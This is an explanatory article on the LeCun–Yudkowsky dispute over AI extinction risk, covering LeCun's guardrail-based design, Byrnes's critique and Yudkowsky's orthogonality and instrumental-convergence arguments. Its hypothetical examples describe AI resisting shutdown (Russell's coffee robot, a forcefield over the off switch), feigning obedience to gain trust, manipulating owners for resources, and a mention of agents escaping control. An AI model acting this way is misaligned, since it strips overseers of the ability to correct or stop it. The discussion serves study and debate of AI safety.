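# Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky's dispute on X over AI extinction risk and the difficulty of alignment

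## The two men and what they said to each other

In April 2023 Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Twitter (now X) about whether artificial intelligence might cause human extinction. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, held that engineers would make smarter-than-human AI controllable and would correct faults as they appeared. Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who had been warning about such AI for about two decades, held that nobody knew how to control it and that a single failure could kill everyone. The exchange was short and bad-tempered, and neither man changed his position.

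### The two men

LeCun, a French-born computer scientist, helped make neural networks practical. These are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal weights, rather than following rules that somebody wrote out. At Bell Labs in the late 1980s he built networks that could read handwritten digits, and their design, the convolutional network, later became standard for recognising images. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and journalists often call the three the "godfathers of AI". In the spring of 2023 he was a vice-president and chief AI scientist at Meta, and a professor at New York University.

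His view carried extra weight because the other two prizewinners were moving away from it. People who thought the alarm was overdone could still cite him as someone who had built the technology. *Most leading AI experts believe that advanced AI could be…*, a forum post from early May 2023, lists where the three stood. Bengio had endorsed a pause in research on more capable AI. Hinton had just left Google to speak openly, and agreed that AI "could figure out how to kill humans". LeCun was still calling the people who warned of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers".

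Yudkowsky is self-taught and came to the subject from outside the universities. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, and started LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. His academic credentials are thin next to LeCun's, but he has great influence on people who worry about AI, as his opponents acknowledge. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no single argument they could answer, and then name Yudkowsky as its "central figure". LeCun has a similar standing on the other side. A LessWrong summary of a long 2024 interview with him, *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, calls him perhaps the most prominent critic of the forum's view of AI safety.

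### The terms, and the spring of 2023

Three terms recur in the dispute. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, or humanity, want it to pursue. A *superintelligence* is an AI system better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. A *hard takeoff* is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence that is too fast for people to respond to.

The two men agree that machines smarter than people are possible. LeCun said at a forum in Paris in November 2023 that AI assistants would eventually become smarter than their users. They disagree about what would follow. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes Yudkowsky's worry as being about machines so much more intelligent than us that people "cannot hope to contain or control them". That definition assumes that people would lose control, and LeCun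 would accept only the "smarter" part. He also called a hard takeoff "utterly impossible". If AI improves slowly, people can see and repair each fault before the next, more powerful version arrives, but after a hard takeoff they might get only one try.

In February 2023 Yudkowsky went on Bankless, a podcast mostly about cryptocurrency. The conversation, known on LessWrong from its *Full Transcript*, spread well beyond the usual audience. "This thing alone cannot end the world", he said of the latest AI, but he expected some of the money pouring blindly into the field to accomplish something. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, the strongest language model the public had yet seen. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.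 Bengio signed it. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little and argued in *Time* magazine for an indefinite halt. LeCun opposed the pause and explained why in a recorded conversation with Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*). On Twitter he wrote that people had "ridiculously overblown" the alignment problem.

### Corporate law and John von Neumann

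In the April thread, LeCun compared setting objectives for a superhuman AI to writing corporate law. His reasoning was roughly that a large company can do things no single person can, so it is in a loose sense a superhuman entity. Societies have written laws for centuries to push such entities towards the common good, and on this view, people setting objectives for a superhuman AI could draw on that experience. The comparison fitted the objective-driven AI he hoped to build, in which designers specify the objectives a system has to meet.

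Yudkowsky answered that companies consist of humans, and that many humans do not add up to one far greater mind. "Humans really scale very poorly, IMO," he wrote. He was not sure that all of Meta's employees "collectively exceed John von Neumann for brilliance in every dimension". Von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who did founding work in game theory, quantum mechanics and computing. His colleagues told stories about how much faster he thought than they did.

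Yudkowsky granted that numbers count for something, since all those employees with spears could overrun a lone defender with one spear. But he said thinking is different, and he gave a chess game as his example. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat "the World", a crowd of internet players who voted on each move with advice from strong players.

If Yudkowsky is right about this, the analogy has a deeper problem than the meaning of "superhuman". The law constrains a company partly through the people inside it. A manager can refuse an order, an accountant can go to the police, and the official who reads the company's filings is about as clever as whoever wrote them. A superintelligence might have no such people inside it, and its regulators would be much less clever than it is. The rules might still hold if following them were one of the system's goals, but whether anyone can give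 it that goal is the alignment problem, which the analogy does not solve.

In a long LessWrong discussion of the thread, one reader who thought Yudkowsky had argued the better case overall did not accept the chess example. In chess, a side gets one move per turn, from a short list of legal moves, however many people are choosing it. But a firm that builds electric cars or writes software can do more things at once if it hires more people, so its output grows roughly in line with its headcount. On this view, the spears are a better model than chess for most real tasks.

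Another reader replied that a group's ability depends on the kind of job. If its members can split the job up, the group can manage about the sum of their abilities, and perhaps more if it is well organised. If the job depends on somebody having one very good idea, the group can do only as well as its best member. "Coming up with loopholes in corporate law to exploit" is a job of the second kind, the reader said, and the closest thing a company does to what people fear from a deceptive AI.

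That reply seems right, though the Kasparov game is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky made it. It was one game, and a crowd that votes on moves will play the most popular move, which need not be the best one any member found. The result therefore reflects voting as much as group thinking. Yudkowsky can do without the game, because he needs only the modest claim that extra people stop helping on some tasks, and that outwitting a regulator is one of them. The point about extra hands doesn't help LeCun much either. If most real work gains from more workers, it also gains from more copies of a program, and copying a program is much easier than hiring.

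Other readers disputed that the law has kept companies aligned, even if a company does count as a superhuman entity. Their favourite counterexample was the East India Company, the English trading company that raised its own armies and came to rule much of India. One reader argued that corporate law as we know it arrived late, after many bloody failures, and that it still fails. This reader said that Shell hid what it knew about the risks of climate change, and also cited Facebook, which had faced a lawsuit accusing it of complicity in genocide.

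LeCun could reasonably reply that the law did catch up. Parliament eventually took away the East India Company's powers, and nobody now expects a trading company to conquer a subcontinent. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, in which things go wrong, some people suffer, and the rules improve. But people can improve the rules only if they survive the failure. A LessWrong commenter imagined offering a corporation a button with a 50% chance of multiplying its revenue by ten and a 50% chance of destroying the Earth. The commenter thought the corporation would press it. Whether or not that is fair to corporations, no later law could repair the bad outcome. So the analogy can reassure only someone who already believes that the first serious failures of AI will be survivable, which Yudkowsky denied.

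### Teenagers, an asteroid and Facebook

LeCun also objected to the talk itself. Yudkowsky's warnings, he said, were frightening people, and they were making teenagers depressed.

Yudkowsky replied that if an asteroid were heading for the Earth, the fact that the news would upset people would be no reason to keep it from them. LeCun took up the image and complained of "scaremongering about an asteroid". The comparison could not persuade him, because it assumes that the danger is real and he thought it wasn't. It does show, though, that the charge of frightening people can't replace the argument about the facts, since the fear is justified if the danger is real and only does harm if it isn't.

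Yudkowsky then noted that LeCun was a lead employee at Facebook and wrote, "You've contributed to a *lot* of cases of teenage depression". He said this mattered only if teenage depression was "an issue of knockdown importance", and that LeCun's conduct could not excuse Yudkowsky's own. His point was that if LeCun treated the mood of teenagers as decisive in an argument about extinction, he should, to be consistent, do the same in an argument about social media. LessWrong readers enjoyed the retort but disagreed about how much LeCun was to blame. One said that as the head of Meta's AI research he was responsible for the recommendation system, which picks what Facebook users see. Another was not sure that the system had ever been part of his job.

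There is some evidence for LeCun's claim that the warnings do harm, nearly all of it anecdotal. That spring, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Yudkowsky for advice to high school students, and Yudkowsky told them not to expect long lives. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* quotes members of an online group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. One wrote of "months of grief", and another had trouble sleeping, eating and focusing. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said he had heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure that AI would kill them within 10 or 20 years, and from others who had stopped because they expected AI to make everyone rich.

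LeCun was still making the charge in a May 2026 interview for Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), saying that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. Angelo (2026) reported the same remarks in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* and noted that no research has yet mapped how warnings of mass job loss affect high school students. The closest figure Angelo cited came from a Gallup poll, in which 31% of people aged 14 to 29 said that AI's development made them anxious or angry, up from 22% a year earlier. But the poll does not separate fear of extinction from other reasons for anxiety, such as fear of never finding a first job.

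LeCun has also made a better version of the argument than the one in the thread. According to The Decoder, he accepts that a risk may be real even though it scares people, and that fear can push people to look for solutions. But he objects that prophecies of certain doom have the opposite effect, because people who feel helpless "just get depressed and give up". Someone who shared all of Yudkowsky's beliefs could still agree with this criticism, because it is about how Yudkowsky talks. Yudkowsky seems to have seen part of the problem. When Elon Musk tweeted in February 2023 that he was feeling some "existential angst" about AI, Yudkowsky warned him that many of the things a person might do to relieve it would make matters worse.

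### The charge of bad faith

The thread might have been forgotten if Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had not published a transcript that same week. His comments on it were mostly furious. He called the corporate-law argument "Obvious Nonsense". He wrote that even readers who thought Yudkowsky overconfident or an arrogant jerk should recognise that LeCun was "acting in bad faith and failing to make valid arguments". He said he would not have bothered if LeCun had held a lesser post, and he promised not to cover him again unless LeCun's views or importance changed.

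Many commenters agreed and speculated about LeCun's motives. Several cited Upton Sinclair's remark that people have trouble understanding what they are paid not to understand. One supposed that LeCun wrote every tweet with Meta's personnel department in mind. Another replied that he could then have kept quiet, since surely nobody at Meta was making him spend his evenings ridiculing people on Twitter.

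The most useful objection came from a reader who thought Mowshowitz had misreported LeCun. Mowshowitz had written that LeCun saw "zero threat", but the tweet he linked did not say that. The reader understood LeCun to believe that the problem looked manageable in various ways, so people should push ahead and reconsider if things looked bleak. Mowshowitz changed the line, but he also cited another LeCun post, from an exchange with the physicist Max Tegmark. LeCun had written there that the worst that can happen is that people fail to find a good way to make such systems safe "and we won't deploy them". Mowshowitz said that if this is the worst that can happen, the risk is zero.

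The reader granted that the sentence suggested an unreasonably low estimate. They also thought "utterly impossible" was too strong for a hard takeoff, and gave a takeoff lasting some months a more than 10% chance. But "we will see the threat and stop" is a different claim from "there is no threat", partly because it can be checked. The reader thought the real disagreement was over how much warning people will get and whether a company like Meta would really stop, which is a much better account of the dispute than anything in the thread itself. Of the two questions, the reader thought the one about warning was more important for technical experts to debate.

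Others asked for a more charitable reading of LeCun. One wrote that he had a Turing Award and a rough plan for building human-level AI, which included a rough plan for safety. If his design won out, making AI safe might be a lot like making cars or aircraft safe, with extensive testing and backup systems. His critics found his confidence absurd because they were picturing a different kind of machine.

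Despite the charge of bad faith, a Facebook conversation from the same days suggests that LeCun was careless rather than dishonest. He told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that neither Bengio nor Hinton thought AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the pause letter, and that Hinton had said in a recent video that it was "not inconceivable" for AI to wipe out humanity. LeCun then said he doubted that Aaronson, at least, feared a "Yuddite-style" hard takeoff. He seems not to have followed how far his own colleagues' views had moved.

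The salary theory has also become harder to defend. In June 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quoted LeCun calling an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". He has since left Meta to start AMI Labs, and *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he was just as dismissive in October 2026. He still has a financial stake in AI, so leaving Meta does not rule out a financial motive, but his Meta salary can no longer explain his views. Forlini's headline is also awkward for LeCun's defenders, because the careful reader on LessWrong had objected to the word "zero" in 2023, and by 2026 it fairly described what LeCun said.

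After that April, each man mainly talked about the other's camp to his own audience. In November 2023, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, said that alarm about AI might be going too far, LeCun posted that the original doomers were "leaving the sinking ship". Yudkowsky kept his view, and in 2025 he published a book on the danger with Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein that a superintelligence could destroy humanity without any ill will, much as builders destroy an ant heap when they put up a skyscraper. Newport went through that interview point by point and noted where he found the thinking sloppy or exaggerated.

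## LeCun's case that AI can be designed to obey

LeCun thinks people fear smarter machines because they assume anything intelligent will want to be in charge. He rejects that assumption, and he has sketched a kind of machine that he thinks would obey people.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In a 2023 post on Twitter, LeCun wrote that humans would still be the "apex species" after AI became more intelligent than they are. He called equating intelligence with dominance "the main fallacy of the whole debate". He argued that the smartest humans do not rule the others and are not the ones who most want to. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, most of whom don't want the leader's job, and LeCun wanted AI to be like those staff.

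He then argued that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate because they evolved to live in groups with a ranking. Orangutans live mostly alone and lack the drive, though they are "pretty darn smart". If the drive comes from social life, a machine will not acquire it just by becoming intelligent. In an article he co-wrote for *Scientific American*, LeCun said that intelligence no more produces a drive for domination than horns do. Somebody would have to build the drive in, and he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 that there are "all kinds of incentive" to make AI systems submissive to people instead.

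He was blunter in other posts in 2023. Harrison Dupré quoted him in *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission* as writing that evolution had given humans drives for "dominance or submission", and that AI assistants would "simply have hardwired drives to submit". Critics replied that people had used similar ideas to justify slavery and colonialism. LeCun then said he did not believe in any natural hierarchy, only that hierarchies exist, and Harrison Dupré thought he had contradicted himself. That dispute about human politics has little bearing on AI, but the word "simply" implies that obedience is easy to build in. An orangutan has no wish to rule, but it doesn't take orders either, so it is no evidence that developers can build the obedience LeCun's argument requires.

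In a reply to the apex-species post on LessWrong, a critic argued that a system could seek control without any drive to dominate, because control helps with almost any goal. An AI whose goals differed from ours might therefore want it as a means. The critic said LeCun was assuming that the goals would never conflict, which amounts to assuming that someone will have solved alignment. The critic added that LeCun's example of a staff member works against him, since dictators often start out in that position. An ambitious system's easiest course might be to do exactly what people expect, so that they let it make more and more decisions, and to stop only once it no longer needs their trust.

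LeCun is right that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, though many people who have seen films about robots believe it does. But this argument does not answer the worry that smarter systems might eliminate us "simply because they don't care about us", as he put it on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He called this preposterous and repeated that machines would not form a competing species or want to dominate. A system could harm us without wanting to dominate us, just as people have cleared much of the orangutans' forest to grow palm oil. To answer the worry, LeCun needs a machine that has to take human welfare into account, and he has proposed a design for one.

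### How the design is meant to work

LeCun does not make this claim for chatbots. They run on large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text, which produce an answer one piece at a time. He told Fridman that critics who call LLMs uncontrollable are right. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), his slides for a Harvard lecture the same month, he called for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is extra training that makes bad answers rarer but does not rule them out.

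LeCun had described his alternative two years earlier in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The paper proposes a system that chooses its actions by searching for the plan that best meets explicit objectives, an approach he now calls objective-driven AI. He presented the paper as a statement of his vision and said that others had already come up with almost all the ideas in it.

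Suppose such a system is driving a car towards a bend. Its perception module summarizes the current situation from cameras and other sensors, keeping what matters for the task, such as the car's speed and the curve of the road. A module called the actor then proposes a sequence of actions, perhaps holding the same speed through the bend. The world model predicts the state each action will lead to, and here it predicts a skid. LeCun notes that a car learning by trial and error might need thousands of attempts to discover that it will skid, whereas a human driver can foresee it.

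The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun calls energy and compares to discomfort, and adds up the numbers. The actor revises its proposed actions to lower the total, and the system predicts and scores again until it finds a plan with a low total. It carries out only the first action, or the first few, then observes the world again and makes a new plan. Control engineers call this method model-predictive control. LeCun's addition is that the system learns its world model, and part of its cost module, from data.

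The cost of a state *s* has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which designers write and the system cannot change. For a robot, it might include terms for a low battery or physical damage, and social terms such as finding human pain unpleasant. TC is the critic, which learns to estimate future intrinsic cost so that the system does not have to simulate everything to the end. LeCun says the intrinsic cost must stay fixed to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

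LeCun's design puts safety rules in this fixed part, the intrinsic cost. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary of the proposal by Meta AI, his employer at the time, lists breaking "hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the things that raise this cost. By July 2023, LeCun had named the idea the *guardrail objective* in slides for a talk at MIT (LeCun, 2023). The design also has a task objective, which measures how far the predicted result is from the goal.

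The Harvard slides illustrate both with a trip from LeCun's New York office to Paris. The upper level of the system plans to reach the airport and catch a plane, and the lower level plans to go down to the street and find a taxi. Guardrails apply at each level and to every predicted state along the way, so the system should choose a slower plan over one that reaches the airport sooner by running somebody over. LeCun's two examples of guardrails on the podcast were to obey humans and to disobey them if obeying would hurt other humans. Fridman said he had heard that before, and LeCun agreed that it might have been in a book. They presumably meant Isaac Asimov's robot stories, many of which are about such rules going wrong.

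The design does have an advantage over a chatbot. A user can sometimes talk a chatbot into giving harmful help with wording that its training did not cover. In LeCun's system, a clever request might change the task, but the guardrail would still score the predicted consequences, including those of any plan to switch the guardrail off. If the world model predicted that people would get hurt afterwards, that plan would score badly, so the system would have a reason to keep the guardrail.

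In the 2022 version, though, the guardrail might not always apply. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate terms, and another module adjusts the weights to suit the task. A fixed safety term has little effect if its weight falls to nearly zero, so designers would have to fix the weight as well. The system also has a fast mode, in which it acts from habit without using the world model or the cost. It can learn these habits by copying plans that the slower mode found, so they would usually be sensible, but the system does not check them when it acts. Engineers could probably fix both problems, but it is harder to decide what the guardrail should contain.

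### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI safe motivations, pressed this point in May 2023 in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepted that LeCun's architecture might lead to controllable AI. But the system's character depends on its intrinsic cost, and he found only a few sentence fragments in LeCun's paper about what that cost should be.

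He thought some of the drives LeCun had suggested, such as hunger, pain and curiosity, would make matters worse. If a robot dislikes having a low battery and works out that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to get control of the charger, perhaps by sweet-talking its owners. Designers could delete hunger and pain, but the system may need curiosity to learn at all. Useful goals cause the same problem. A system that wants to design a better solar cell has a reason to stop people switching it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point in his joke about a robot, that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

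LeCun's list also includes kinder drives, such as pleasure at human joy. Byrnes tried to work out how engineers would build such a drive. They might pay people to watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are happy or whether one is praising the robot. They would then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and add it to the intrinsic cost.

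Byrnes then imagined the robot strapping people into beds and giving them heroin through a drip, so that they keep thanking it for leaving the drip on. The people would be joyful, full of praise for the robot and free of pain, so the network might give the scene the highest score. He did not insist on this exact outcome, but thought something like it was likely.

The raters in this story never saw anything like the beds, so the network's score for them is unreliable. The critic's scores are also unreliable for plans that would lead to new situations. A planner makes such errors more dangerous because it searches for high-scoring plans, including those that score well only by mistake. Byrnes calls this an adversarial problem in which the AI is the adversary. Machine-learning researchers already know a milder form from image classifiers, which can misidentify a picture after changes too small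 for a person to notice.

Byrnes anticipated the objection that a vision paper is vague about everything, so it is unfair to single out this part. He wrote that if somebody proposed to bioengineer a new intelligent species, with only a few vague sentences on whether it would care about humans, the right response would be to halt the rest of the project until they had sorted that out. That seems too strict for a design that nobody had yet built, and LeCun himself has compared debates about AI safety to debates about airliner safety in 1890. But he can't excuse the vagueness by saying it is too early for details while also telling audiences, as he did at Harvard, that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction".

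LeCun seems to have come closest to an answer ten months later, when Fridman asked him about unintended consequences. He said that designing guardrails was "not a simple problem" and that there would be no silver bullet and no mathematical proof of safety. Engineers would add guardrails gradually and correct the ones that turned out wrong, much as they had made turbojets reliable. In his Harvard slides, he proposed the same method for solving alignment, with testing in sandboxes, closed-off environments where a mistake should do no damage.

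This describes how people would look for a good cost function, and it may well work for faults that show up in tests. Byrnes had already argued that engineers can't simply patch the problem he raised once they can reproduce a failure. A patch removes one badly scored plan, and the next search can turn up another in a situation that nobody tested. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a response to Byrnes, proposed changes to the design that might meet his objections (H-JEPA is LeCun's name for the layered world model). But a LessWrong commenter who spent several weeks on LeCun's framework reported "nothing particularly convincing" and said that LeCun had not solved alignment.

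### An illustration with numbers

A small invented example shows where a guardrail can fail. Suppose a system picks the plan with the lowest score, and that

score = task cost + 10 × predicted harm.

It has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | Task cost | Actual harm | Predicted harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

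Plan A is slow but safe. Plan B does the job better, but the system correctly predicts the harm it would cause and chooses A instead. Plan C is as harmful as B, but the system predicts only a tenth of the harm, so it chooses C by a wide margin. The guardrail works as its designers wrote it, but the system still chooses a harmful plan because the guardrail depends on accurate predictions of harm.

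A heavier penalty helps up to a point. With any multiplier above 80, plan C ranks below plan A. But a multiplier of 100 would also reject a useful, harmless plan whose harm the system wrongly estimated at 0.05. And if the system predicted no harm from plan C, no multiplier would be large enough to rank it below plan A.

The problem gets worse as the system considers more plans. Suppose it underrates one harmful plan in a thousand as badly as it underrates C. If it considers ten harmful plans, there is about a 1% chance that at least one is underrated this badly. If it considers ten thousand, there almost certainly is one, and the system is likely to choose it because of its low score. LeCun could reply that a more capable system would also have a better world model and make fewer of these mistakes. It might, but safety would then depend on prediction improving at least as fast as search.

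LeCun's slides also include a better defence than a heavier penalty, in which the world model produces a range of possible outcomes and the system plans for the worst of them. If the predicted harm from plan C ranged from 0.05 to 0.5, the system would score C at 6 and choose A. This works when the system's predictions reflect its uncertainty, but not when it is confident and wrong, and LeCun lists "planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems still to solve. It also wouldn't help with Byrnes's heroin drips, where the system might correctly predict what would happen to the people in the beds but count it as good.

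### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun sounded less certain in the spring of 2023 than he does now. He posted that alignment would be manageable and easier than many people claimed, but that this was "mere speculation" without a design for human-level AI. In March 2024 he gave Fridman a fuller account, in which people would start with systems about as smart as a cat and improve the guardrails as the systems got smarter. He expected many groups to do this, and said that if one group's system went rogue, the well-behaved ones could stop it. In the Harvard slides, these are the "Good Guys' AI police". For instance, a propaganda bot would have to get past your own AI assistant, which would treat it as spam.

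The AI police are a second line of defence that depends on the first, because they must be obedient themselves. They must also be roughly as capable as the systems they pursue. LeCun may need them more than he admits, because he wants the main AI systems to be open source, with a shared minimum set of guardrails. He calls the guardrails immutable, meaning that the system cannot change them, but a person who downloads the system could edit its code to remove them.

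LeCun confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years, as the company was putting more of its effort into LLMs (Fortune, 2025). His new company, AMI Labs, is named after "Advanced Machine Intelligence", the term he uses in his slides for the kind of AI he wants to build.

In an October 2026 interview with Forlini, LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the headline referred to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their makers' control, which he blamed on human error. He was also harder on his opponents, calling effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a strong interest in AI risk, "super toxic". *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) takes its title from what he said about Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

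In Seoul later that month, LeCun said that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current systems were not smart enough to control humanity, according to a Korean news site (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He still ruled out a hard takeoff, because he expected gradual progress in many fields. He also said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. He was less relaxed in 2024, when he called LLMs uncontrollable and wanted safety to come from something other than fine-tuning. The two statements are compatible, because stopping a system from giving certain answers is easier than controlling everything it does.

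LeCun's confidence has always depended on people doing the work to make AI safe. In Seoul he said that AI development would be safe if people set proper safety standards. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a session from his time at Meta, reports his argument that major harm is extremely unlikely when engineers build the systems properly. He expects people to do this work, including writing the guardrails, so he is not worried.

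On its website, AMI Labs promises AI that is "controllable and safe" and that plans its actions "subject to safety guardrails", but it does not explain how it will write or test the guardrails. This may be fairly easy in some of the markets it names, which include industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. In a chemical plant, for example, a guardrail can be a limit on pressure. A sensor measures the pressure, and engineers already agree on how much is too much. AMI Labs could therefore sell safe and useful products for years without needing the general definition of harm to people that Byrnes was asking LeCun to give.

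## Yudkowsky's case that intelligence does not bring benevolence

Yudkowsky does not claim that a superintelligence would want to dominate anyone, so LeCun could be right about orangutans and still be wrong about the danger. Yudkowsky's case has four parts:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (*orthogonality*).
2. Very different goals give an agent the same reasons to stay running and gain resources (*instrumental convergence*).
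3. Training shapes how an AI behaves, but does not install the goal its designers had in mind.
4. Against a superintelligence the first serious failure is the last, so people can't rely on trial and error.

Yudkowsky has made similar arguments since at least 2016, when he gave the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) a similar list of statements and asked which ones Caplan denied. Caplan immediately agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

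The best-known versions of this case are Yudkowsky's March 2023 article for TIME and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. In the article, he wrote that if somebody builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He thought people could in principle make an AI that cares about them, but "we are not ready and do not currently know how". He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He did not expect anyone to adopt this plan. When critics accused him of proposing nuclear strikes, he added a note saying he meant conventional strikes, even if the other country threatened nuclear retaliation.

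### Orthogonality

Yudkowsky and Soares explain orthogonality with tiny titanium cubes in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a person who has to sell such cubes to feed a family. This person would work out how to make as many as possible, and would keep going even though cubes are boring. So a mind can have all the skill it takes to fill the world with cubes. Another mind could have the same skill and simply want the cubes. It might answer every question on an ethics exam correctly and still make cubes, because knowing what people call good is different from being motivated by it.

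LeCun has little reason to dispute orthogonality. In his own design, engineers write the intrinsic cost separately from the world model, which makes sense only if a system's goals don't follow from how much it understands. But orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible. It rules out only the idea that a clever enough machine would become kind by thinking about it. Yudkowsky and Soares say it doesn't show how hard it is to build an AI with one goal rather than another. Someone could therefore accept it and still think it is easy to make an AI kind.

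### Instrumental convergence and the coffee robot

LeCun publicly debated the second claim in 2019, after he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published their *Scientific American* article against fear of an AI takeover. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and a LessWrong post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, reproduces the discussion. The commenter Elliot Olds objected that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because it can't make money while it is off.

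Stuart Russell then put the point mathematically. He imagined a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the reward is 1 and the chance that the human intervenes is *p*, the robot can expect 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. It will therefore press the button however small *p* is, though nobody gave it any hatred, wish for power or survival instinct.

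LeCun answered that once the coffee has arrived, the robot no longer has a motive to protect itself, and people can turn it off. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives with no safeguards, and "rather incompetent" not to have a way to add more safeguards later. He also argued that even a brilliant machine is open to physical attack, as people are to viruses, and that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. He compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but nobody would leave out the brakes.

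Russell did not address the answer about the coffee having arrived. That answer is weak because the robot attacks the human before the coffee arrives, and Olds's stock-market AI would never reach a point where it had made enough money.

The answer about brakes is better, because a simple safeguard does fix the problem as Russell first stated it. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty *c* for harming the human. Pressing the button now earns the robot 1 − *c*, so it leaves the button alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*. But Zador, who was on LeCun's side, happened to describe a way round this when he said that a robot powerful enough to kill everyone could just as well put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. That would hurt nobody, so the robot would avoid the penalty and still get its full reward. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is also something "we are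 trying to avoid". Designers could add a penalty for forcefields too, but another participant, Richard Mallah, thought there were too many such caveats to write down one by one.

LeCun then offered Facebook as an example of people correcting an objective, since the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun called the story "unremarkable", since side effects appear and people deal with them.

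The recommendation system example supports both of them. Competent engineers chose a bad objective and then replaced it. But they could replace it because the system had no way to stop them. Russell's robot would try to stop them, because with a new objective it might not fetch the coffee.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate. But orangutans, unlike people, don't make long plans. People want money because it is useful for almost any purpose, even though evolution gave them no instinct for it.

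By the end, the two sides were closer than their tone suggested. LeCun thought they might agree that nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives and must do so when something goes wrong. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system with bad objectives that were "(somehow) un-modifiable". Russell's argument about the off switch offers an explanation of how that could happen. Yoshua Bengio, who was in effect moderating, suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem and that Russell was not, because of what was at stake.

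### What training leaves open

Russell's robot at least has the objective its designers wrote. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's developers have less control. Developers score a neural network's behaviour rather than writing goals into it, and then use *gradient descent*, which nudges every weight in whichever direction improves the score.

*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than…*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, but it might instead care about bright colours, approving looks from its owner, or moving its arm in smooth patterns. Any of these would get the barn painted and earn the same score, so the training would not favour one over another. The difference would show only later, in a new situation. An AI that wants approving looks might, with more power,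 find easier ways to get them than painting.

Their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, and they did, but they came to want things like sex and tasty food. When sperm banks gave men the chance to have hundreds of children, few were interested. The authors also ran an online poll offering, for one dollar, to put one of the respondent's chromosomes into each of a million children. People have 46 chromosomes, so this is genetically worth about 21,739 children, but 48.9% of more than 1,500 people said no. The authors warn against taking the poll too seriously, because the respondents were mostly Yudkowsky's Twitter followers and the offer came from a "shady superbeing".

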